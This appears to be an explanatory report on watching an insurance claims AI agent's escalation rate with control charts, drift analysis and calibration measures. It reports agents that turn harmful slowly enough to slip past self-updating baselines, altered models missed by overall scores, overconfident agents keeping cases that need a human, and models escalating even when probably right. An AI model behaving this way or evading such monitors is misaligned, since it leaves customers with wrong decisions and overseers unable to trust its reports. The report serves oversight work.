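| 8 | 1,148 | 52 | 36 | 168 |

The running total triggers an alarm in week 8. An ordinary chart would not have triggered one in any week, because its lower limit is about 1,103 claims and no week came close to that. The running total also gives a rough date and size for the change. It was last at zero in week 2, and the average since then is 1,156 escalations a week, or 11.6%.

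*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, compares how long the two charts take on average to sound an alarm. Converted to the claims agent's weekly rate, the comparison looks like this:

| True escalation rate | Ordinary chart (weeks) | CUSUM (weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.0% (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 11.8% | 155 | 38 |
| 11.7% | 44 | 10 |
| 11.4% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
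| 11.0% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The first row gives the time between false alarms, so longer is better there. The CUSUM chart detects small changes much sooner and still gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for large changes, and many practitioners run both. If the weekly figures vary more than chance would explain, the CUSUM's allowance and alarm level need the same correction as the ordinary chart's limits.

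Lowering the alarm level brings all alarms forward, including false ones. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, measured this trade-off with records from a hospital in Bristol, England. They tracked how many newborns had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. Among first-time mothers the normal rate was 0.60%, and the chart was meant to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With the alarm level at 1, the chart would on average take 710 births to detect such a rise and give a false alarm every 1,730 births. At 1.5, it would take 1,300 births, with a false alarm every 4,420. Sibanda and Sibanda chose the lower level because low scores were rare and they didn't want to miss a return to the hospital's earlier, worse rate. They caution that an alarm doesn't prove that care has got worse, and recommend checking for data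 errors before looking for other causes.

Their chart updates after every birth, and the insurer could update one after every claim. To detect a fall from 12% to 9%, it would add 0.034 to the total for each kept claim and subtract 0.288 for each escalated one, again never letting the total go below zero. Each adjustment is the natural logarithm of the event's probability at 9% divided by its probability at 12%, which is ln(91/88) for a kept claim and ln(9/12) for an escalated one. At a true rate of 12%, the total keeps dropping back towards zero. At 9%, it rises by about 0.0046 per claim on average. By a standard approximation, an alarm level of 8 would give about one false alarm a year and would detect the fall after about 1,500 claims, or roughly one day.

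### Checking often and checking many segments

Staff who release a new version of an agent usually want to know within days whether its escalation rate differs from the old version's. When the rates are the same, a conventional test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, but only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) explain in *Always Valid Inference* that if the analyst keeps looking and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate can more than double by 10,000 observations. With no limit on the number of observations, it reaches 100%.

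Johari and colleagues propose tests that remain valid however often anyone looks. These tests calculate how probable the data are if the rate differs, divided by how probable they are if it doesn't. In the simplest version for the claims agent, each kept claim multiplies this ratio by 91/88 and each escalated claim multiplies it by 9/12. If the true rate is still 12%, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. Staff can therefore check it after every claim and declare a difference as soon as it reaches 20. If the new version's true rate is 9%, reaching 20 takes about 650 claims on average, or nine days for a version that receives 5% of the insurer's traffic. Since nobody knows the size of the difference beforehand, Johari and colleagues average the ratio over many possible sizes.

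Unlike a release, drift has no known start date. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends CUSUM-style charts to cases in which the operator doesn't know the exact probability distribution of the data before or after the change, and still guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for its own detector with an alarm threshold of *A*, the probability of a false alarm within the first *m* observations is at most *m* / *A*. An insurer that made one observation a week and set the threshold at 1,000 would have at most a 5.2% chance of a false alarm in the first year.

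Watching many segments also multiplies false alarms. Suppose the insurer divides its claims by type and region into 50 segments of about 200 claims a week each. With three-standard-error limits, it can expect a false alarm in one of the segments about every seven weeks. With two-standard-error limits, it can expect more than two every week. To get no more false alarms from all 50 charts than from a single chart with three-standard-error limits, it would need limits of about four standard errors. For 200 claims, those limits are roughly 3% and 21%, and few real changes are large enough to move the rate outside them.

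Watching only the total isn't safe either. In the experiments with deliberately altered models, a single overall score would have missed the change because the change was concentrated in a few areas of behaviour. Sibanda and Sibanda compromised by splitting their births into two groups, first-time mothers and others, whose normal rates differed by a factor of two. The insurer could similarly track the total and a few segments chosen in advance, either because mistakes there are expensive or because their normal rates are very different.

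### Baselines that absorb a decline

All these methods compare the current rate with a baseline, which the operator must estimate and may later revise. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of the company's guidance for running agents, lists the escalation rate among the measures where subtle drift first appears. It recommends that operators collect two to four weeks of data on each agent before setting alarms, and show deployments on the same dashboard as unusual readings. An unusual change in behaviour should go to a person for review, but a problem with speed or errors can go to an automated investigation.

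Two to four weeks is a short baseline. Anhøj and colleagues say reliable limits need at least 20 to 25 data points, approximately. Four weeks of daily figures meet that minimum, but they include only four Saturdays and, for an insurer, perhaps no storms. The first limits should therefore be provisional.

AWS also recommends updating the baseline continually, using weekly windows for agents that are changing quickly and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It rightly warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually make every day look abnormal, even if the agent has changed for good reasons. But a baseline that updates itself can hide the gradual change it is supposed to catch. Suppose the claims agent's rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each week, and the insurer compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks. The latest rate will typically be only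 a quarter of a point below that average, well inside limits of about one point on either side. A noisy week might set off an alarm, but the next would usually be back within the limits, and staff would put the alarm down to chance. After 30 weeks the rate would have fallen by three points, to 9%.

With a fixed baseline of 12%, the CUSUM chart described above would typically raise an alarm around week 7, when the rate is still 11.3%. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found the same trade-off in simulated groups of agents, where fixed baselines raised alarms over legitimate learning and self-updating baselines missed an agent that turned harmful slowly enough.

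An operator can keep both kinds of baseline. The self-updating one reveals sudden changes, while the fixed one shows how far the rate has moved since someone last examined it. The fixed baseline should change only when a person has explained the difference, and the log should record the date, the old and new values, and the explanation. Otherwise, small, unexplained revisions would hide a gradual decline, just as automatic updates do.

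## Checking whether the incoming cases changed

Once an operator knows that a change in the escalation rate is real, the easiest explanation to test is that the agent is receiving different work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification less often on simpler tasks, so a run of easy tasks would lower its rate even if the agent stayed the same. An operator that records the type of each case can often confirm such a shift from its own log, but cases can also change in ways the log doesn't show.

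### Three kinds of shift

Each case has an input, which is everything the agent sees, and a label, which is the right answer. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of distribution shift. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In *label shift*, the proportions of right answers change, but cases with the same right answer look as they did before. A third kind, *concept shift*, is a change in the right answer to the same input.

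For the claims agent, let the label be whether a claim needs a human:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the escalation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | The claims that arrive | Whether a given claim needs a human | Up or down, depending on the agent's confidence on the new claims |
| Label shift | The share of claims that need a human | What each group of claims looks like | Moves in the same direction as the share |
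| Concept shift | Whether a given claim needs a human | The claims that arrive | Possibly none |

Suppose the insurer launches a phone app and customers begin to write shorter descriptions of the damage, which is a covariate shift. An agent that notices that details are missing will escalate more, while one that fills them in with assumptions may escalate less.

The effect of label shift can be calculated from the agent's sensitivity of 80% and false escalation rate of 4.4%. If 100 claims that need a human replace 100 that don't, the agent escalates about 76 more claims and misses 20 more. The escalation rate is then a reasonable measure of how hard the work is only if the additional hard claims resemble the old ones.

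Suppose a court rules that the insurer's policies cover a kind of slow leak that the insurer has always refused to pay for. The claims look the same as before, so unless someone updates the agent's instructions, it will keep refusing them with the same confidence. If 300 such claims arrive each week and the agent decides 290 of them without escalating, missed escalations rise from 200 to 490, but the escalation rate stays at 12%.

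To look for concept shift, the insurer could ask handlers to decide a random sample of last year's claims again under today's rules. If they decide 12 out of 200 differently, about 6% of the old answers are out of date. Analyzing confidence scores or claim types would not reveal this shift, because neither has changed.

An agent's inputs can also change for reasons that have little to do with customers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists changes to the agent's tools, outdated information in its long-term memory, and feedback loops in which its own actions alter its environment. If the claims agent refuses every claim without a receipt, customers will learn to attach receipts, and next month's claims will look different. A record of the inputs therefore needs to include what the tools returned as well as what the customer sent.

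### Splitting a change into case mix and behaviour

Demographers have long had to compare overall rates for populations with different compositions. A town with many elderly residents can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts how Evelyn Kitagawa proposed in 1955 to split such a difference into two parts, one due to differences in the rates within each group and the other due to differences in the sizes of the groups.

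The same method works for escalations. Suppose the claims agent escalates 5% of simple claims and 33% of complex ones, and complex claims normally make up 25% of the total but only 14% in a mild month.

| | Simple claims per week | Escalated (5%) | Complex claims per week | Escalated (33%) | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal month | 7,500 | 375 | 2,500 | 825 | 12.0% |
| Mild month | 8,600 | 430 | 1,400 | 462 | 8.9% |

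The overall rate falls by three percentage points although the agent treats both types of claim exactly as before.

Usually both parts move at once. Suppose complex claims fall from 25% to 20% of the total, while the agent's escalation rate for them falls from 33% to 25%. The rate for simple claims stays at 5%. The overall rate is then (80% × 5%) + (20% × 25%) = 9%. Kitagawa's formula divides the three-point fall as follows:

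change in overall rate = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (average share × change in rate)

Across the two periods, the escalation rate averages 29% for complex claims and 5% for simple claims. The share of complex claims fell by 5 points and the share of simple claims rose by 5, so the change in mix accounts for (−5% × 29%) + (5% × 5%) = −1.2 points. Complex claims average 22.5% of all claims and their escalation rate fell by 8 points, which accounts for 22.5% × −8% = −1.8 points.

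Using averages treats the two periods symmetrically. If the insurer used the old rates to calculate the effect of the mix, it would get −1.4 points, leaving −1.6 for the agent's behaviour. With the new rates, the split would be −1.0 and −2.0. None of these methods is wrong, but an operator that switches between them from month to month could create a false trend.

Dividing claims into two types is rarely enough. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives a version of the formula for cases described by many features. To apply it, the insurer would use last year's log to train a statistical model that predicts whether the agent will escalate a claim, given the claim's features. Running that model on this month's claims gives the rate to expect if only the mix had changed. Any gap between that rate and the actual one is the part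 that the recorded features can't explain. As the title indicates, common ways of dividing the total further among individual features can misattribute the effect.

### How the split can mislead

The 1.8 points that the formula attributes to behaviour may still come from a change in the cases. Suppose 32% of complex claims involve disputed liability, and the agent escalates half of those and 25% of the rest, which gives the usual 33% overall. If claims with disputed liability stopped arriving, the rate for complex claims would drop to 25% without any change in the agent. The insurer would see that the cases had changed only if it recorded disputed liability as a separate type.

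A more serious error can occur if the agent decides which claims are complex. Suppose it becomes overconfident and labels 1,100 of the 2,500 complex claims as simple, then escalates only 5% of those. The log would contain 8,600 simple claims and 1,400 complex ones, with an overall escalation rate of 8.9%, as in the mild month. Using the formula, we would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the mix of claims. The claim type should therefore come from something the agent can't influence, such as the customer's policy, the amount claimed or a form filled in before the agent sees the case.

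New types of case need separate treatment because they have no earlier rate to compare with. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) addresses this problem in credit scoring, where banks check whether a model still separates good borrowers from bad ones. It calculates separate effects for new products, discontinued products, and changes in the mix of products common to both periods, and treats only the remaining change as evidence that the model has deteriorated. If the insurer began to cover pets and received 500 vets' bills a week, of which the agent escalated 2%, the overall rate would fall from 12% to 11.5% even though the rate for the old types of claim was still 12%.

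### Three medical systems whose rates moved

Researchers have documented similar changes in medical systems that flag patients or scans for attention. The alert rates of these systems, like an escalation rate, depend on the cases, the scores and a threshold. But these systems are not agents, and they leave the patients they don't flag in the care of doctors and nurses.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital switched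 the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

Wong and colleagues say that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. Their weekly figures show these two effects appearing one after the other. In the first week after the initial case, the share rose from 9% to 11% only because there were fewer patients. The number of alerts fell slightly, from 921 a day to 911. By the third week, the drop in patients could explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a share of 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from additional alerts.

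Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their data how many of those alerts were right. They add that even accurate alerts might have prompted the wrong care for patients with Covid-19, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

In the next case, the scores changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system for reading mammograms at two London screening services. The system ran silently alongside the human readers, without affecting care. After about two weeks, it was recommending recall for further tests for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The target was at most two percentage points above the human rate. Cancer outcomes take years to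 confirm, so the researchers used the recall rate as a stand-in and reset the threshold.

The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue. In both the earlier evaluation and the live test, a randomly chosen breast with cancer would have scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 98% of the time, judged by the cancers found at screening. But the level of the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, which Kelly and colleagues had set on scans from around 2016. One likely cause was newer equipment. In the earlier evaluation, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, and the mix of women had changed.

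After the reset, the recall rates were 6.7% and 10%. The target was the human rate, 4.7% at both services, so the second service was still well above it. An insurer could have the opposite problem if a new photo format made the agent slightly more confident about every claim. The agent's escalation rate would fall even though it ranked claims as well as before, and a higher threshold would correct the error.

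In the third case the patients' records probably changed more than the patients did. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models on older records from two German hospitals and ran them on later years to simulate live use. At the first hospital, the alert rate for sepsis rose by almost half in three years:

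| Sepsis model | Alert rate | Patients with sepsis | Ranking accuracy (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hospital, 2018 | 11.9% | 1.7% | 96.3% |
| First hospital, 2021 | 17.2% | 1.7% | 95.6% |
| Second hospital, 2019 | 12.8% | 3.7% | 97.4% |
| Second hospital, 2021 | 12.8% | 3.9% | 98.4% |

AUROC is the ranking measure used in the mammography study. Since sepsis did not become more common at the first hospital, most of the extra alerts must have been false. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14% of alerts in 2018 and 10% in 2021 could have been correct. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found a similar rise in false alarms for delirium and kidney injury, while the share of missed patients stayed stable.

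They suggest the likely reason is that staff recorded more observations about each patient, giving the models more material that could raise a score. This explanation is incomplete, because records also grew longer at the second hospital, where alert rates stayed flat. Even so, agent operators could easily overlook that a longer chat history or an extra attached document changes the agent's input even when the underlying problem is the same.

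### Why unfamiliar cases can lower the rate

An agent does not always become less confident on unfamiliar cases, so a shift in the incoming cases may not raise the escalation rate and alert the operator. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found, in experiments with Google's Gemma 3 27B, that language models tend to decline when their confidence is low. But an agent that is wrongly confident will keep cases it should hand over.

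*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as a system that routes customer messages might. The smallest model was right 73% of the time on familiar kinds of task, but only 28% of the time on financial news posts, which it had to sort into 20 topics. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 18 percentage points on the familiar tasks and 58 on the news posts. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 91% to 86%.

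A stricter threshold would not have solved this. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other tasks and then tested it on two unfamiliar ones. Among the 5% of answers it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were still wrong.

Operators sometimes train a separate model to estimate whether an answer is right. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) examines such estimators in systems where a small model escalates hard questions to a larger one. The estimators learn which kinds of question are easy in the training data, and this knowledge doesn't transfer to a new set of questions. A question that only looks like an easy one can therefore get a high score. Signals taken from the model as it answers, such as the consistency of its answers, need no training data and so avoid this problem.

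The same shift in incoming cases could lower a system's review rate or raise it to 100%, depending on whether the system has a check for unfamiliar inputs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon, and an error estimator that decides which days an expert should review. Yu, Liu and Zhang warn that the estimator can wrongly give low risk scores on a new river, which would mean fewer reviews. They therefore added a gate that raises the risk score whenever a day's measurements lie far from the training data. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the gate flagged every day.

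Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. The gate also cannot detect concept shift, in which the measurements look normal but the right answer has changed.

Some systems do become more cautious on harder cases. *SIFT* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful and declines to judge 51% of cases. It declines more often when the reasoning is longer, the language or model is unfamiliar, or the final answer is wrong. The cases it does judge are therefore easier than average, which makes comparisons over time harder. If the claims agent escalated most of the hard claims after a storm, its miss rate could stay low, but that rate would cover an easier set of claims than before.

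### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If an operator has a confidence score for every case, it might hope to estimate the agent's accuracy on new cases without waiting for anyone to check them. Garg and colleagues proposed an influential method for doing this in 2022, called *average thresholded confidence*. It has two steps:

1. Take a set of old cases with known answers and find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate.
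2. Apply that threshold to the new cases. The share below it is the estimated error rate.

Of every 10,000 claims, 1,000 need a human, so the claims agent would have been wrong on 10% if it had decided them all itself. Suppose 10% of claims have a confidence below 71%. If 14% fall below 71% next month, the method estimates that 14% of that month's claims need a human.

Like an escalation rate, the estimate is the share of cases below a threshold, so Garg and colleagues' experiments help show when such a share can track the difficulty of the work. On new photographs collected to match ImageNet, and on similar natural variations, one version of the method differed from the model's true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6 points for averaging the model's confidence. Across their tests, the method was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

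It did much worse when the new pictures showed subtypes absent from training. On four collections designed to test this, the average error was between 7 and 18 points. An operator most needs a reliable estimate in these conditions, for example when a storm causes kinds of damage the agent hasn't seen.

If the claims agent escalates every claim below 75% confidence, every claim it keeps is above the method's 71% threshold, so the method would estimate that none of the kept claims are wrong. To estimate the miss rate, the insurer would have to use an audit sample of kept claims to fit a second threshold, the confidence below which 2.3% of the kept claims fall.

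### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy for every kind of shift. Even someone who knew all the old cases, their answers and all the new inputs would still need an assumption that determines the right answers to the new inputs.

An example with small claims shows why. Suppose the agent always pays these claims, and 10% of them are inflated. Customers ask for a round sum in 60% of inflated claims and 20% of honest ones, so 24% of all small claims are for round sums. One month, that share rises to 32%. There are at least two possible explanations:

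- **Covariate shift.** More claims are for round sums, but a round sum is as suspicious as it was before. A quarter of round-sum claims were inflated, as were 5.3% of the others. The share of inflated claims is now (32% × 25%) + (68% × 5.3%), or about 12%.
- **Label shift.** More customers are inflating their claims, but honest and dishonest customers each choose round sums as often as before. For the total to reach 32%, the share of inflated claims must have risen to 30%, because (30% × 60%) + (70% × 20%) = 32%.

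The insurer sees identical claims in both cases, but the agent's error rate is 12% in one and 30% in the other, so a method that gets the rate right in one case must get it wrong in the other. Checking even 50 of the claims would probably show which case is true, since an auditor would expect to find about 6 inflated claims in the first and 15 in the second.

Newer methods improve the estimates without removing this limit. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident and an imbalance between common and rare classes often makes this worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that methods of this type commonly assume that the right answer to a given input hasn't changed, which rules out concept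 shift.

Correcting the threshold without labels can fail for a similar reason. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies a signal that indicates when a video model has seen enough to answer. On an unfamiliar test, the signal was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen for the new data. One standard correction for label shift starts from how often the signal indicates "ready", but that rate depends on the wrong threshold. An insurer that tried to correct the claims agent's threshold from its escalation rate would have the same problem.

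### What abstaining models do under shift

Saeed and colleagues also tested whether language models abstain enough when the cases change. They used a risk score that combined the model's confidence with other signs of uncertainty, such as the gap between its two most likely options. They used labelled data to choose a threshold for this score, intended to keep errors among answered cases below 10%, then applied it to nine shifted sets of tasks.

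On average, both models abstained more often on shifted cases than on familiar ones. The rate rose from 11% to 44% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 62% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Average error rates on the answered cases stayed below the 10% limit, at about 5% and 6%. Using the model's top probability alone as the score was less safe. For the smaller model, errors exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests, compared with 5 of 27 for the combined score.

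Some bad failures don't show up in the averages, however. In one set of simulations, the larger model abstained on every message from bank customers, which was safe but left all the work to people. On exam questions from many subjects, it answered two-thirds and got 16% of those wrong. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some familiar questions, so every answer was wrong. The larger model abstained on only 17% of them, barely more than the 11% for ordinary questions. A claims agent choosing between "pay" and "refuse" could make the same mistake when the right response is to ask for more evidence.

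Both models are far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents, and the larger one generally did better, so the figures may overstate the problem for current agents. The failures are harder to dismiss, because a model can abstain more often overall and still answer cases it shouldn't.

Label shift was the hardest kind to detect from confidence. Saeed and colleagues changed how often each topic appeared in a stream of news articles. Detectors based on confidence, or on how unusual each article looked, detected the change in at most 1% of streams, because each article still looked familiar. A test that compared the mix of the model's recent answers with the usual mix detected 95% of the changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 articles. It gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

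The insurer can run the same test on the decisions it already logs. For example, the agent might normally pay 7,900 of the 8,800 claims it keeps each week and refuse 900, then one week pay 7,700 and refuse 1,100 while the escalation rate stays at 12%. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, which gives 200²/7,900 + 200²/900 = 49.5. It would exceed 3.8 by chance alone only one week in twenty, although ordinary variation between weeks calls for a higher limit, as it does for control charts. The insurer would know from this result that the claims or the agent's decisions had changed, and reviewers could start with a sample of the refusals.

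## Checking whether the agent's confidence or ability changed

If the escalation rate falls by more than the mix of cases can explain, the agent may have changed. It may have become more confident without getting better at the work, or it may now be right about cases it used to get wrong. Either change could lower the claims agent's rate from 12% to 9%, but the first causes more wrong decisions and the second causes fewer.

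### Overconfidence works like a lower threshold

A claims agent that overstates its chance of being right by 10 points has an effective threshold of 65% instead of 75%. The table shows what this costs on five claims when a review costs $20 and a wrongly settled claim costs $80.

| True chance of being right | Agent's confidence | Cheapest decision | Agent's decision | Extra cost, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
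| 60% | 70% | Escalate | Escalate | $0 |
| 66% | 76% | Escalate | Keep | $7.20 |
| 70% | 80% | Escalate | Keep | $4.00 |
| 74% | 84% | Escalate | Keep | $0.80 |
| 80% | 90% | Keep | Keep | $0 |

Keeping the second claim costs 34% × $80 = $27.20 on average, which is $7.20 more than a review.

Only claims that the agent has a true 65% to 75% chance of getting right are affected, so the fall in the escalation rate depends on how many claims lie in that band. If 300 of the week's 10,000 claims are spread evenly across it, the rate drops from 12% to 9%. The agent gets about 30% of those 300 wrong, so missed escalations rise from 200 to 290. At an average extra cost of $4 per claim, the insurer loses about $1,200 a week. If the agent overstated its confidence by 5 points, half as many claims would be affected at half the average extra cost, for a weekly loss of $300.

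DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a bias in either direction raises the expected cost. If the agent understated its chances of being right by 10 points, it would escalate every claim on which its actual chance was below 85%. It could have settled some of these claims itself at an average cost of between $12 and $20, less than the $20 cost of a review.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows how much confidence alone can change how often a model declines to answer. Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B the same 500 multiple-choice questions, with an option to decline, while altering the network's internal activity to make it more or less confident. From the lowest confidence setting to the highest, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but because it answered many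 more questions, wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43 per 100 questions asked.

### Measuring calibration

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even calibrated confidence can be useless. The claims agent would be right on 90% of claims if it decided them all, so it could report 90% confidence on every claim and be perfectly calibrated. With a 75% threshold, it would never escalate anything.

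Three measures are common:

- The *calibration gap* is average confidence minus the share of answers that were right. It is positive for an overconfident agent.
- *Expected calibration error* sorts answers into groups by confidence, such as 70–80%, and finds the gap in each group. It then averages the sizes of these gaps, ignoring their signs and giving larger groups more weight.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower scores are better, and the score also improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

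All three measures can look good even when the agent is overconfident on one type of case and underconfident on another. Suppose the claims agent is 80% confident on each of 100 theft claims and 100 water-damage claims, and is right on 65 of the theft claims and 95 of the water-damage claims. It is right on 160 of the 200, or 80%, so its calibration gap is zero. Its expected calibration error is also zero, because all the claims fall in the same confidence group. Its Brier score is 0.16, only slightly worse than the 0.14 of an agent that reported 65% on theft and 95% on water damage. But if the agent escalates claims when its confidence is below 75%, it escalates none of the theft claims, although it should escalate all of them. The insurer would discover this by calculating the calibration gap separately for each type of claim.

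ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence every time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

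Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. It was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books, but slightly underconfident about questions that almost nobody could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The evidence points more consistently to overconfidence on agents' tasks, which are longer than multiple-choice questions. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before they started. All of them overestimated it, by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 38 (Qwen3.5-9B). On harder tasks, their estimates fell less than their success rates did, so the gap grew by two or three points. An agent like this would escalate more often on harder tasks, but not often enough.

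*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence in their actions consistently exceeded their success rate. It concluded that the scores are useful for ranking cases but need correcting before anyone treats them as probabilities. An insurer that wants to apply a 75% threshold therefore has to check its agent's scores against known outcomes first.

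Current models can be very good at declining when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering partially, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The lowest share is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. This measure is similar to the share of cases needing a human that an agent fails to escalate. However, a model that declined every question would score 0%, so the figure is informative only alongside the model's accuracy.

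### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed *Act or Escalate?* to measure an agent's confidence and its threshold separately. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, against records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

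Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple rule was for cases of that kind, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

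| Family | Implicit thresholds |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | mini: 53%; nano: 91% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92%; 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85%; Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |

As the threshold rises, a model goes from acting despite a good chance of being wrong to escalating even when it is probably right. The values over 100% come from extending a straight line fitted to the results, and mean that the model would escalate more than half its cases even if the rule were always right.

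Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of the eight thresholds was within five points of the 75% that suits the insurer's costs.

To estimate confidence, the researchers left out the accuracy information and recorded how often each model escalated. They found the stated accuracy at which the model had escalated at the same rate, and treated it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The method assumes that a model responds to its own doubts as it does to a stated accuracy. Some models also escalated more at certain higher stated accuracies than at lower ones, so individual estimates are rough.

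An average can hide large errors in an agent's confidence. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low, for one type of loan case, to 27 points too high, for one type of Wikipedia comment.

A model's confidence did not predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of the models tested, yet it had one of the highest thresholds. An operator who saw it escalate often might wrongly conclude that its confidence was low.

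### Reasoning, cost instructions and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models closer to the best policy for when an error costs four times as much as an escalation, as it does for the insurer. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original set-up | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
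| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With more reasoning, Qwen predicted more accurately but also escalated less often, so its choices about when to escalate were no better overall. Cost information alone had almost no effect on Qwen, but GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points. This improvement contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that cost information alone had no effect.

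Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers used examples to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of training.

But the training taught the model to do the arithmetic, not to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy information, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At the insurer's cost ratio, it then made the cheaper choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Claims don't include an accuracy figure, so the insurer would have to supply one from its own records, such as how often handlers had agreed with the agent on similar claims.

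### What a model upgrade can do to the rate

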